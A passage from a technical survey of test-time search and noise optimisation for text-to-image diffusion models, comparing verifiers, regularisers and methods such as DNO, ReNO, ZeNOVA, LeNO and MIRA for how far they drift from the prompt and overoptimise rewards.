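Each table above reports only one search budget, so neither can show whether CLIPScore fell steadily during the aesthetic search or only at the start. Ma and colleagues report intermediate budgets for the ensemble. With FLUX on DrawBench, Gemini's rating for accuracy to the prompt rose from 89.4 without search to 91.3 after 4 search iterations, 92.0 after 16 and 93.8 after 64. The overall grade rose from 84.3 to 85.2, 86.4 and 88.1 at the same budgets. On these prompts, more search with the ensemble kept moving images towards the prompt. They report no such series for the aesthetic predictor alone, where it would be most useful.

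Another verifier uses neither the prompt nor human ratings. It gives higher scores to finished images that are similar to the clean image the network predicted shortly before the end. Three versions, each with 16 search iterations, left CLIPScore within 0.01 of its starting value, with a reference drift of about 1.8 nats each. This verifier is a practical counterpart of the scrambled-hash reward, which also moves the outputs away from the reference but not from the prompt.

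*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger search budgets. Its generators build an image from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds a text, and aren't diffusion models, so the search selects among partial sequences instead of starting noises. The main generator, FlexTok, orders its tokens from coarse to fine. The first token settles the general subject and later tokens add detail, so a verifier can score a rough version of the whole picture very early. In most token-based generators, the first tokens describe only the top left corner.

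Gao and colleagues ran beam search on FlexTok to maximize CLIPScore, keeping five partial images and trying ten continuations of each. The table shows how the results for 300 captions changed with the number of selection steps per image. Without search, CLIPScore was 80.4, on a scale 100 times larger than in the previous tables.

| Selection steps | CLIPScore (target) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
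|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.9 | 4.51 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 87.7 | 4.52 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 4.52 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 98.3 | 4.49 | 0.60 |
| 128 | 104.2 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 111.5 | 4.41 | 0.43 |

Up to 64 steps, ImageReward improved along with CLIPScore, the search's target, although the search didn't use ImageReward. Beyond that, CLIPScore rose faster than before while ImageReward fell, losing more than half of its earlier gain. This is overoptimisation if we accept ImageReward as a stand-in for the true reward. Janus, a generator with ordinary grid tokens, did worse. Increasing the selection steps from 4 to 576 raised its CLIPScore from 87.5 to 92.2, while its ImageReward fell from 0.24 to −0.19.

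With the number of selection steps fixed at nine, widening FlexTok's beam from 2 to 25 partial images raised CLIPScore from 86.4 to 101.7 and ImageReward from 0.33 to 0.61. At a CLIPScore of about 102 to 104, wide search and frequent selection both had an ImageReward of about 0.6, so these results don't show that wide search is safer. The wide search may have stopped before the decline began.

Here too, rewards that don't depend on the prompt caused only a limited loss of agreement with it. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used a text prompt that described a scene for an object, and searched for images that resembled a reference photograph of that object. Similarity to the photograph, measured with DINO, rose from 32.5 to 50.9, while agreement with the text fell from 34.1 to 33.1.

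At the other extreme, search alone can make the images match the prompt. Gao and colleagues removed the text input from FlexTok's generator, so it could produce images of anything, and used the verifier to select those that matched the prompt. The results were correct for 85% of prompts that named one object, compared with 97% for the normal generator without search, but for only 33% of prompts that named two. This is a very large reference drift relative to a generator that has never seen the prompt, and its purpose is almost entirely to move the images towards the text.

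### Eight verifiers compared

Gao and colleagues also ran the same FlexTok search with each of eight verifiers and with an ensemble of all eight. The table gives the percentage of images that were correct according to GenEval's object detectors. Likelihood is the probability the generator assigns to the token sequence. Grounded SAM is a rule-based verifier that finds the requested objects and checks their number, colour and position. CycleReward scores how well the image and text can be recovered from each other.

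| Verifier | Overall | Two objects | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 57 | 56 | 59 | 16 |
| Aesthetic score | 59 | 68 | 50 | 13 |
| Likelihood | 60 | 66 | 63 | 14 |
| Grounded SAM | 60 | 51 | 58 | 31 |
| PickScore | 61 | 69 | 70 | 12 |
| CycleReward | 62 | 69 | 59 | 18 |
| CLIPScore | 63 | 72 | 63 | 20 |
| HPSv2 | 66 | 77 | 74 | 16 |
| ImageReward | 67 | 81 | 71 | 27 |
| Ensemble of eight | 67 | 74 | 74 | 17 |
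| GenEval's own evaluator | 76 | 83 | 81 | 41 |

No verifier lowered overall accuracy, not even the aesthetic predictor, which made images with two objects more accurate but lowered accuracy by nine points on prompts that specify a number of objects. Perhaps attractive pictures tend to show their objects clearly, which makes the objects easier for a detector to confirm, while nothing in the aesthetic score discourages an extra one. A user whose prompts all contain numbers would see prompt drift even though accuracy improved on the benchmark as a whole.

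The last row is the result of searching with the benchmark's own test as the verifier, which shows roughly how much this search could gain with a perfect verifier. The best realistic verifiers reached about half of that gain.

A rule-based verifier can help limit drift because its score has a maximum. Grounded SAM's score reaches 1 when an image meets every condition, and further search can't raise it. Gao and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder to overoptimise than a score with no maximum. It isn't a complete safeguard, because they also saw aesthetic scores fall in some searches that used it.

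### Cheaper candidates allow more drift for the same computation

Several methods published in 2026 reduce the computation needed for each candidate, so a search can consider more candidates with the same total computation. For any rule that returns one of n independent images, the reference drift is at most log n − (n−1)/n. A rule can return a given kind of image only if at least one of the n draws is of that kind, and best-of-n already favors high-reward images as much as this constraint allows. The limit depends on the number of candidates, not on the computation used for each, so these methods allow more drift for the same total computation.

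*Flash-BoN* makes rough drafts by stopping the denoising early, skipping some of the network's layers and estimating others from previous steps. It then finishes only the best draft. The main difficulty was choosing among so many drafts. When a vision-language model rated them from 1 to 10, drafts tied for the top score on over 80% of prompts, and at least 20 drafts tied on roughly 30%. Picking at random among tied drafts applies no selection pressure, so the extra drafts were largely wasted and added no drift from the prompt. *Flash-BoN* therefore discards the lower-rated half and has the model compare the remaining drafts in pairs, which restores the selection pressure and so the potential for drift.

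*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) judges candidates from the blurry prediction of the finished image that a diffusion model makes early on. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the number and layout of objects are often visible in these previews after 8 of 40 steps. Reward models trained on finished images don't score the previews reliably. Given one image that ended up with the right number of objects and one that didn't, ImageReward picked the right one 52% of the time from previews and 72% from finished images, where guessing would give 50%. Keystone instead scores each preview by asking a question-answering model specific questions, such as "Are there exactly four bananas?", and taking the lowest answer score. It was right 86% of the time from previews.

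The search begins with eight noises, keeps four after step 8 and two after step 16, and returns the better finished image. It uses 144 function evaluations, slightly fewer than the 160 for best-of-4, but its limit on reference drift is the same as for best-of-8, 1.20 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. The extra drift moved images towards the prompt: GenEval accuracy was 68% for a single image, 76% for best-of-4 with VQAScore (the strongest rival verifier) and 82% for Keystone. For prompts about position, the figures were 26%, 37% and 57%. The comparison favours Keystone somewhat, because its position score applies GenEval's rule for deciding whether one object is to the left of another. But its advantage also held on average across four generators on two benchmarks that use other metrics.

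Fan and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that finishes the first candidate if its preview scores well enough and tries others only if it doesn't. This version reached 80% with an average of 73 function evaluations. It saves computation and keeps outputs for easy prompts closer to the reference, since it mostly searches when the generator was about to fail.

A better verifier can also help without previews. In a second round of human checks, Bhatnagar found that best-of-16 from the original Stable Diffusion model trailed the fine-tuned model by 6.5 percentage points when an 8-billion-parameter verifier chose the image, and by 2.3 points when the verifier was almost five times larger. Part of that improvement may be chance.

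A faster substitute for the generator can screen starting noises for some properties, such as brightness, but not for how well the image will fit the prompt. Many image models have a distilled version, trained to produce an image in one to four steps instead of dozens. In *ProxySearch*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave the same 32 noises to a full model and its one-step version and compared how the two sets of images ranked. The rank correlation was as high as 0.80 for simple statistics such as brightness, but at most 0.12 for CLIP similarity, ImageReward and aesthetic score.

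ProxySearch uses the fast model to screen 64 noises for a requested brightness and contrast, passes the best eight to the full model, and returns the image that scores highest on a reward such as GenEval's check. Compared with an ordinary search over eight images, it needs 16% more denoising computation, and the limit on drift rises from 1.20 to 3.17 nats. On FLUX, its images came 23% closer to the requested look, and GenEval accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 81.6% for the ordinary search. The additional drift affected brightness and contrast but not agreement with the prompt. In smaller tests with 50 prompts, accuracy fell by four points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two points on SDXL, a difference of only two prompts and one prompt respectively.

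In one of Kim and Lee's control experiments, the full model generated all 64 images and the search selected for prompt agreement, ignoring the requested look. The average distance from that look was 0.306, almost the same as the 0.304 with a smaller pool. This establishes that a bigger pool alone doesn't produce a requested look, which was the control's purpose. It doesn't establish that selecting for prompt agreement leaves brightness and contrast unchanged, because the average covers two opposite targets, one with brightness 0.72 and one with 0.22. For any image between the two, the distances to both brightness targets add up to 0.50, so the search could have made every picture brighter and the average would hardly have changed.

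### When leaving the prompt is the aim

If a prompt asks for something harmful, the operator of an image service wants the output to drift from the prompt. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) describes a method that uses extra computation to cause this drift. The method is a related kind of search, but it keeps the starting noise and changes the generator's internal representation of the prompt, so the log n limit on noise selection doesn't apply.

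During generation, the method uses CLIP to compare each predicted clean image with a list of prohibited concepts. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, it adjusts the prompt's representation with a few gradient steps, then restarts from the same noise. It repeats this up to a set number of times, which is the budget.

Sakurai and colleagues tested the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that other researchers had optimised to produce nudity. A detector found nudity in 73% of images without the defence, 20% with up to three rounds of three steps, and 5% with up to five rounds of five. For ordinary captions, CLIPScore fell from 25.9 to 25.3 with either budget. The larger budget therefore moved images further from the harmful prompts, while their drift from ordinary captions stayed small and nearly constant.

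The threshold separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones because an image that never comes close to a prohibited concept triggers no adjustment, however large the budget. The time per image stayed at about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds for ordinary prompts but rose from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds for harmful ones. The separation also worked for individual cartoon characters on Stable Diffusion 3.5. With the larger budget, image-text agreement fell from 23.9 to 13.1 for prompts that named a character on the list, but only to 23.6 for prompts that named other characters.

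Longer lists of concepts to avoid made the separation harder to maintain. When Sakurai and colleagues added the style of Picasso to a list of nudity and two characters, FID for ordinary captions worsened from 12.8 to 27.2. They attribute this to competing constraints, because a picture must avoid every listed concept at once, and each addition leaves fewer ordinary pictures that do.

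## Optimising the noise by gradient, and limits placed on the noise

Every image that best-of-n returns comes from noise the generator could have drawn by itself. A search that follows the reward's gradient changes the noise directly, and within a few dozen steps it can reach noise that random drawing would practically never produce. The generator was not trained on such noise, so its output can lose realism and its connection to the prompt. Most gradient methods therefore restrict the noise, which helps, but no restriction guarantees that a particular image still shows what the prompt asked for.

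### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, studied the basic procedure. It starts from ordinary Gaussian noise and repeats four steps:

1. Generate an image from the current noise.
2. Score the image with the reward.
3. Pass the gradient of the score back through every denoising step, to find how each entry of the noise affects the reward.
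4. Move the noise a small distance in the direction that raises the reward.

Others had already optimised noise this way, for example to generate music. Tang and colleagues proved that if the reward varies smoothly with the noise and the optimisation steps are small enough, the average reward never falls from one step to the next. They also used a stochastic sampler and optimised the fresh noise added at each of its 50 sampling steps. The search can then adjust about 836,000 numbers instead of the 16,384 in Stable Diffusion 1.5's starting noise, and the reward rises faster.

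With a penalty on unusual noise, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.37 without search to 5.75 after one minute per image, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after about five. Best-of-n reached only 6.53 in ten minutes, enough time for roughly 300 candidates.

Problems arise when the reward conflicts with the prompt. In one run without the penalty, Tang and colleagues used the prompt "black duck" and rewarded the average brightness of the pixels. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. They call this out-of-distribution reward hacking, meaning that the pretrained model would no longer produce such an image. But Stable Diffusion can presumably draw a white duck when asked, so this is better evidence that the image drifted from the prompt than that it left the model's distribution. Their toy example shows outputs leaving the distribution more clearly. They trained a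 small diffusion model to generate points on a ring and rewarded closeness to a target outside it. After 1,000 gradient steps, every point had left the ring.

### Typical noise in many dimensions

The density of Gaussian noise is highest when all entries are zero, yet random draws never come close to that point. The reason is that there is far more room further out. For noise with d entries, the probability density of its length ρ is proportional to

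ρ^(d−1) · exp(−ρ²/2)

The first factor accounts for the volume growing with length, and the second accounts for the density falling. Their product peaks at a length of √(d−1). For 16,384 entries, the typical length is 128, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The probability of a length below 120 is less than one in 10²⁸, so no feasible best-of-n search would encounter one.

Noise can also have the right length and still be very unusual. Suppose we add 0.5 to each of the 16,384 entries and then rescale the noise to a length of 128. The average entry is now about 0.45. In ordinary noise the average has a standard deviation of 1/128, so this average is 57 standard deviations from zero. No single entry looks odd, because values near 0.45 are common.

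A gradient search can make a change of this size quickly. Tang and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam moves each entry by about 0.01 per step while the gradient keeps pointing the same way, so 50 steps can shift every entry by up to 0.5. In practice, gradients push some entries up and others down, but a coordinated shift of this size is equally improbable for any pattern of signs.

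Tang and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion with two unusual kinds of artificial noise. An all-zero input produced an image with nothing recognisable in it. They also got a poor image when they drew a quarter of the entries at random and repeated them four times, which gives the vector almost exactly the right length but makes its four quarters identical.

### Penalties on length and on simple statistics

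*ReNO* (2024) applies gradient search to models that generate an image in a single step, such as SDXL-Turbo, so the gradient has to pass through the image network only once. A search takes 10 to 50 gradient steps and 20 to 50 seconds per image. It raised some scores on T2I-CompBench and GenEval by over 20%, so it mostly moved images towards the prompt. Its reward combined ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, all of which take the prompt as input.

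ReNO's penalty depends only on the noise's length. It is the negative logarithm of the length's probability density, which, apart from a constant, is

ρ²/2 − (d−1) · log ρ

This penalty is smallest when the noise has its typical length and rises as the noise gets shorter or longer. It stops the noise from shrinking towards zero or growing without limit, but it barely penalises the shifted and rescaled noise above.

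The regulariser from Tang and colleagues tests more than length. It cuts the noise into m short pieces of k entries each, with k = 2 by default, and computes two quantities. One is the length M of the average piece, which should be near zero. The other is how far the pieces' covariance matrix lies from the identity matrix, which it should match if the entries are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Standard inequalities limit how often Gaussian noise produces deviations this large. For the average, the limit is

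2 · exp( −m·M² / (2k) )

or 1 if that is smaller. The shifted and rescaled noise has 8,192 pairs and an M² of 0.4, so its limit is about 2·e⁻⁸¹⁹. The search maximises the reward plus γ times the logarithms of the two limits. The logarithms are near zero for ordinary noise and strongly negative for unusual noise.

The method averages the penalty over 100 random shuffles of the entries at each step, to avoid depending on one particular way of dividing the noise. The drawback is that the average depends only on the noise's values, not their positions, so sorting ordinary noise into a smooth ramp from −4 to 4 wouldn't change the penalty.

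Tang and colleagues tested the regulariser by rewarding brightness on prompts for black animals and darkness on prompts for white animals, using 1,000 random starts. With the regulariser, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched the prompt better throughout, according to CLIPScore and a separate image-text matching model. In several examples the search brightened the background and left the animal black. Some backgrounds were almost pure white or black, which earlier work had found the base model couldn't produce from prompts alone. Tang and colleagues count these backgrounds as a success, and they may be one for the user, but they also mean that the regulariser still allows a large reference drift.

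When the reward was the aesthetic score, regularisation barely changed the speed of optimisation and kept the held-out HPSv2 and PickScore from falling. The risk was already lower because the aesthetic predictor gives low scores to broken images.

### Projecting the noise and the gradient

A penalty competes with the reward, so a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh the penalty for unusual noise. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, replace the penalty with a fixed set of allowed noises. They define this set using the Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In white noise, every frequency has the same strength on average. The sorted ramp would fail this test because nearly all its strength lies in the lowest frequencies.

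The method groups the independent Fourier coefficients into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies. In each block, the magnitudes must add up to 8√π (about 14.2) and their squares must add up to 16, which are the average sums for Gaussian noise. Random Gaussian noise comes close to meeting these conditions. In a million draws of 65,536 entries each, the lowest cosine similarity between a draw and the nearest noise that meets them was 0.988, where 1 means the same direction.

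At each step, the method replaces the reward gradient with the nearest vector in the allowed set, uses it to update the noise, and then replaces the updated noise with the nearest vector in the same set. This projection has an exact formula and takes 0.04% of the running time. Projecting the gradient also gives every frequency band the same overall strength, so bands where the original gradient was weak get larger updates. This may be why the reward rises so much faster.

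The main experiment used FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and ran 200 gradient steps with the aesthetic score as the target. The ReNO row uses the penalty weight that gave it the best scores.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.83 |
| Gradient search, no restriction | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.268 | 0.41 |
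| ReNO's length penalty | 7.23 | 0.219 | 0.289 | – |
| Tang and colleagues' regulariser | 7.02 | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.70 |
| Projected gradient only | 8.65 | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.77 |
| Projected gradient and noise | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.85 |

The unrestricted search lost half of its ImageReward score without reaching a higher aesthetic score than the restricted ones. In this experiment, unusual noise made the images worse, and there was no trade-off between reward and safety. The full method raised the target score by almost three points while all three held-out scores stayed level or rose slightly. With 60 steps, which took 70 seconds, it reached 7.12, compared with 6.65 for best-of-200.

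The images still moved a long way from the reference. Hwang and Sung compared sets of 1,125 images using FID. The distance between two unsearched sets was 14.5, and the distance between a searched and an unsearched set was 26.8. Measures of diversity hardly changed, and Hwang and Sung interpret the shift as an improvement. The held-out scores offer some support for that, but FID alone doesn't show whether a set is better or only different. Other targets had small side effects. With PickScore as the target on 1,000 prompts, HPSv2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.71 to 5.62.

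The allowed set also includes some very unusual noise, because it restricts the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up. If all the waves peaked at the same place, the noise could meet every condition and still have one entry of about 227, while ordinary noise of this size rarely has an entry above 5. A gradient search that starts from ordinary noise may never find such a vector, but being in the set doesn't prove that noise is typical.

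### Searching without a gradient

Some rewards have no usable gradient, such as a count of objects or the output of a text-recognition system. A search can estimate which way to move the noise by trying small random changes, but with a few candidates and thousands of dimensions, the estimate is mostly error. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (Chang and Ye, 2026) found that these errors often push the noise vector away from its typical length, and image quality then deteriorates quickly.

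Their method, ZeNOVA, handles the direction and the length of the noise separately. Each round uses 16 candidates:

1. Draw four completely fresh noises, one after another. Switch to a fresh noise if it scores higher, and occasionally if it scores slightly lower.
2. Mix the current noise with new random noise in 12 different ways and score the resulting images. Early rounds use mostly new noise, and later rounds make only small changes.
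3. Average the 12 random changes, with much more weight on those that scored well, to get a direction of improvement.
4. Turn the noise in that direction without changing its length.
5. Adjust the length in a separate small step, which includes a pull towards the typical value.

ZeNOVA combines information from all the neighbours, whereas the Zero-Order Search of Ma and colleagues moves to the best one. ZeNOVA also treats length separately. In a version without the fresh draws and the gradual narrowing, removing this separate treatment lowered ImageReward from 1.70 to 1.40, below the 1.69 of best-of-n.

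Chang and Ye compared methods on SDXL-Turbo, searching on either ImageReward or PickScore and using the other as a check. ZeNOVA used 400 evaluations when searching on ImageReward and 800 on PickScore, and the gradient methods took the same numbers of steps. ORIGEN is a gradient method that adds random noise at each step.

| Method | ImageReward (target) | PickScore (check) | PickScore (target) | ImageReward (check) |
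|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.05 | 22.88 | 21.54 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-n | 1.69 | 23.28 | 23.19 | 0.89 |
| ReNO | 1.74 | 22.96 | 25.10 | 0.78 |
| ORIGEN | 1.82 | 21.18 | 24.23 | 0.93 |
| ZeNOVA | 1.81 | 23.36 | 23.46 | 1.03 |

When PickScore was the target, ReNO raised it almost twice as much as ZeNOVA did but improved the check by only half as much. ORIGEN's search on ImageReward pushed the check below its value without search. This is good evidence that gradients make it easier to exploit a reward's peculiarities. However, ReNO normally stops after 10 to 50 steps, far fewer than the 400 or 800 used here, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ReNO behaves in ordinary use.

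ZeNOVA had only a modest advantage over best-of-n on some tasks, scoring 0.733 against 0.723 with GenEval as the target. It is designed to sample from a tilted distribution, but for most rewards Chang and Ye set β to 1,000. At that value, a noise whose reward is 0.01 higher gets 22,000 times the weight, so the tilt hardly limits drift in practice. Stronger selection also made the images for a prompt more alike, although ZeNOVA kept more variety than competing methods at the same reward.

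### From the noise distribution to the image distribution

The restrictions so far apply to one noise at a time. A different approach limits the whole distribution of noises that the search returns, which also limits the drift of the images. The argument uses the data-processing inequality, the general form of the rule that sorting two distributions into the same bins never increases their KL divergence. A deterministic generator with a fixed prompt sorts noises in this way, because each noise gives one image. If q is the distribution of searched noises, p₀ the Gaussian, and G the generator, then

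KL( G(q) ‖ G(p₀) ) ≤ KL( q ‖ p₀ )

where G(q) is the distribution of images made from noises drawn from q. The right-hand side involves only noise, so nobody has to compute the probability of an image.

The image drift can be much smaller than the bound. In the one-pixel example, every positive starting value produced a fly. If a search always picked exactly 3 as the starting value, the noise divergence would be infinite, but every image would be a fly, so the image drift would be log 2, or 0.69 nats.

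*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) uses this inequality to train a network that modifies the noise before generation. If the modification adds f(z) to the noise z and never sends two noises to the same place, the divergence in the noise is

½·E‖f(z)‖² + E[ tr J − log det(I + J) ]

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The second term is small when f changes little from one noise to the next, and it vanishes for a constant shift. The paper therefore uses the first term as the penalty, which is just half the average squared length of the modification.

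By this formula, small coordinated changes can move the noise distribution a long way. Adding 0.05 to each of 16,384 entries would be invisible in any one of them, but it produces a KL divergence of 20.5 nats. Best-of-n would need about two billion draws to drift that far. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so adding 0.5 produces 2,048 nats. These figures are upper bounds for the images, which may change much less.

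### A learned correction with a bounded divergence

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) trains a network to make a similar correction using only scores, without reward gradients. The method, LeNO, takes the starting noise z and the prompt, predicts a shift, adds a little random noise of spread σ and rescales the result to z's original length. In training, it tries 32 random variations of the correction for each starting noise and learns to favour those that scored better than the rest of their group. The image generator stays frozen. After 5,000 training steps, each new image needs one correction and one generation, with no search.

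The divergence of the corrected noises from the Gaussian is at most

E[s²] / (2σ²)

where s is the length of the predicted shift. The proof first considers a network that predicts no shift. Adding random noise and restoring the length then gives exactly Gaussian noise again, because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. A predicted shift changes only the centre of the added noise, and two Gaussians of spread σ whose centres are s apart have a divergence of s²/(2σ²). Computing the corrected noise from the starting noise and the added noise is a fixed operation, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase this divergence. Generating the image can't increase it either.

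LeNO uses σ = 0.2. A shift of length 0.5, which is tiny compared with the noise's length of 128, gives a bound of 3.1 nats, about the same as best-of-64. A shift of length 3 gives 112 nats, which would be no practical restriction. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the trained shifts are small.

On SDXL-Turbo, training on ImageReward raised that score from 0.76 to 1.02, compared with 1.20 for a best-of-n search with 800 evaluations per image. Choosing the best of 50 corrected images reached 1.44 with 100 evaluations. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues trained on each of three rewards in turn, and the other two rose each time. For example, training on PickScore raised ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.13. With SANA-Sprint, another one-step model, and the same four-part reward as ReNO, accuracy on GenEval rose from 0.67 to 0.70. These changes were small and mostly towards the prompt, and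 the images kept nearly all their variety.

Kim and colleagues also varied the weight on the penalty in the training objective. A weight of 0.01 gave an average gain in ImageReward of 0.25, compared with 0.19 without a penalty. The uncertainty on each figure was about 0.1, so this is only weak evidence that some restriction increases the reward. A weight of 1 reduced the gain to 0.01. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models (2026)* also trains a separate model, which gradually transforms Gaussian noise into the tilted noise distribution.

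### Individual noises and the prompt

The data-processing inequality gives no useful bound for a single optimised noise, because any single point has infinite divergence from the Gaussian, even if it was an ordinary random draw. Testing each noise for typicality doesn't solve this, because a search could return the same typical noise on every run and pass every test, even though the distribution of its results would be as far from the Gaussian as possible. The regularisers and the projection therefore give no bound on reference drift, although the experiments suggest they protect image quality.

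Neither kind of restriction ensures that the image still matches the prompt. One ordinary noise in ten gives a picture without a fly, so a search can remove every fly with as little as 2.30 nats, and LeNO's bound would permit 3.1 nats for a shift of length 0.5. A search on the aesthetic score could move to one of those noises without triggering any of the penalties above. This is a reason to penalise changes in the image instead, as Zhai and colleagues do.

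## Measured drift of images as optimisation steps increase

The most direct measurement so far comes from *MIRA*, whose estimate of image drift grew substantially over 50 steps of gradient search on the noise. The estimate stayed near zero under the paper's own search method, also called MIRA, which penalises changes in the image. Because that penalty is the same quantity as the estimate, the independent checks matter more than these results.

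Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), Tang and colleagues' gradient method, and ran DNO with its noise regulariser. The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 prompts of the form "generate an image of a cat", each naming a different animal. Every search took 50 gradient steps, and both methods adjusted the noise at all 100 sampling steps, about 1.6 million numbers per image. The rewards were the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2, PickScore, and two simple scores, one favouring bright images and the other dark images.

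### The image penalty

MIRA lowers the following loss:

loss = −r + β · (S₀ − S), where S = Σ σ_t² · ‖s_t‖²

r is the reward of the current image, and raising it lowers the loss. The sum S runs over the denoising steps t, and s_t is the diffusion model's score at step t, the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. For Gaussian noise, the score is the noise divided by its spread σ_t, with the sign reversed, so each term of S is the squared length of the noise at that step, in standard units. S₀ is the same sum for the noise where the search began, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

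The difference S₀ − S is a proxy for the KL divergence between images generated from the adjusted noise and from the original noise. The divergence between the two full denoising paths is at least as large, and each path is a chain of Gaussian steps. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a Gaussian step is minus half the square of its deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The difference between the two paths' total log-probabilities is therefore (S₀ − S)/2, and β absorbs the factor of two.

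S₀ − S can be negative, unlike a real KL divergence, because the formula compares only the lengths of the two noises and ignores their directions. Zhai and colleagues attribute small negative values in their measurements to the limited number of samples, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the noise at one step is (3, 4) on the first path and (−3, −4) on the second, both have a squared length of 25, so the penalty is zero even though they point in opposite directions. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, use the squared length of the difference instead, which is 100 in this example and can't be negative. They also compare the two predictions for the same noisy image, whereas MIRA takes S₀ and S from separate runs.

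MIRA's penalty also pushes S upwards at every step, even after S has passed S₀. This is because the algorithm computes S₀ once, before the search begins, so only S changes from step to step. In practice the reward seems to push S downwards, and the two effects may roughly balance.

Another problem with calling the penalty an upper bound on drift is that the KL divergence between two different images is infinite once the search has fixed every noise sample, so no finite penalty can bound it. The derivation makes more sense when the search fixes only the starting noise and leaves the later noise random, but the experiments adjusted both. Zhai and colleagues leave the tightness of their approximation to future work. The penalty is probably best treated as a heuristic and judged by its results.

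### Drift and reward after 50 steps

Averaged over the 45 prompts, S₀ − S grew substantially for DNO with more optimisation steps and stayed near zero for MIRA. MIRA's optimiser is designed to control this quantity, so its flat line is mostly evidence that the control worked. DNO's rising line is more informative because DNO doesn't use this quantity, but Zhai and colleagues fitted no growth law to it. Its units also aren't reliable nats, so it can't be compared with the log n curve of best-of-n.

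CMMD, the distance between sets of images in CLIP's embedding space, provides an independent check. DNO's images had a CMMD of 0.281 against 900 unsearched images of the same animals, and MIRA's had 0.063. Zhai and colleagues report only one value per method, so these figures don't show how the distance changed over the 50 steps. They also give no CMMD for a fresh set of unsearched images, so it is unclear how much of the 0.063 is ordinary sampling variation.

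The rewards may explain part of the gap. The last column of the table gives image-text agreement after searching on the aesthetic score.

| Method | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.37 | 0.278 | 20.39 | −0.12 | 0.09 | – |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 0.321 | 21.37 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 24.07 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 0.287 | 25.57 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 22.96 |
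| MIRA | 5.65 | 0.285 | 21.16 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 25.96 |

MIRA raised the aesthetic score by 0.28, compared with 3.68 for DNO and 0.74 for best-of-50. We would expect little drift from a search that barely raises its target. A fair comparison would stop DNO as soon as it reached an aesthetic score of 5.65 and measure its drift there, but the study doesn't include one. If the CMMD values come from the aesthetic searches, MIRA drifted further per point of reward than DNO.

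MIRA's CLIPScore was three points higher than DNO's, which is reasonable evidence that its images matched their prompts better. But without a CLIPScore for images generated without search, we can't tell whether MIRA improved agreement with the prompt or only lost less of it than DNO. Nor can we tell how far best-of-50 drifted from the prompt, if at all.

The results for the brightness and darkness rewards support the penalty much more strongly. MIRA kept 87% of DNO's gain in brightness and 84% of its gain in darkness, so by this measure the two methods searched almost equally hard. In the darkness example, DNO's image turned almost completely black and lost the prompt's "white cat", while MIRA's kept it. In the brightness example, the prompt asked for a black animal, but DNO's image became far too white. These are chosen examples, but across all 45 animals, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DNO in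 78% of comparisons for brightness and 64% for darkness.

### Trading reward for agreement with the prompt

To choose β, Zhai and colleagues ran searches for dark images with several values and five random seeds, and plotted the reward and CLIPScore against the number of steps. With a larger β, the images darkened more slowly but CLIPScore stayed higher. The search overoptimised when β was small and hardly raised the reward when it was large. They settled on 0.2 for the aesthetic score, 0.5 for HPSv2 and PickScore, 0.8 for darkness and 1 for brightness. The right β therefore depends on the reward and has to be found by trial.

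The study also notes that stopping early would give a higher CLIPScore and a lower reward. Agreement with the prompt therefore fell with more steps, which makes this plot the study's most direct measurement of prompt drift. It also raises the question of whether the penalty does anything that fewer steps would not.

Another of their experiments varied the number of sampling steps while keeping the number of gradient steps fixed. DNO's aesthetic score rose with more sampling steps, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. They took this as a sign that DNO was hacking the reward. A more ordinary explanation is that each extra sampling step gives the search another 16,384 numbers to adjust, so it can reach a higher reward without exploiting a flaw in the reward.

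Some rewards have no gradient, such as the size of the image as a JPEG file. For these, a variant called MIRA-DPO keeps two noises, generates an image from each and labels the one with the higher reward the winner. It then changes the noises so that S₀ − S, the estimate of drift, becomes larger for the winner than for the loser. The update uses this estimate as a stand-in for the reward and increases it for the winner. In two examples, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit, DNO's image became nearly blank while MIRA-DPO's still showed the animal. Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens.

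### Comparisons by people and by GPT-4o

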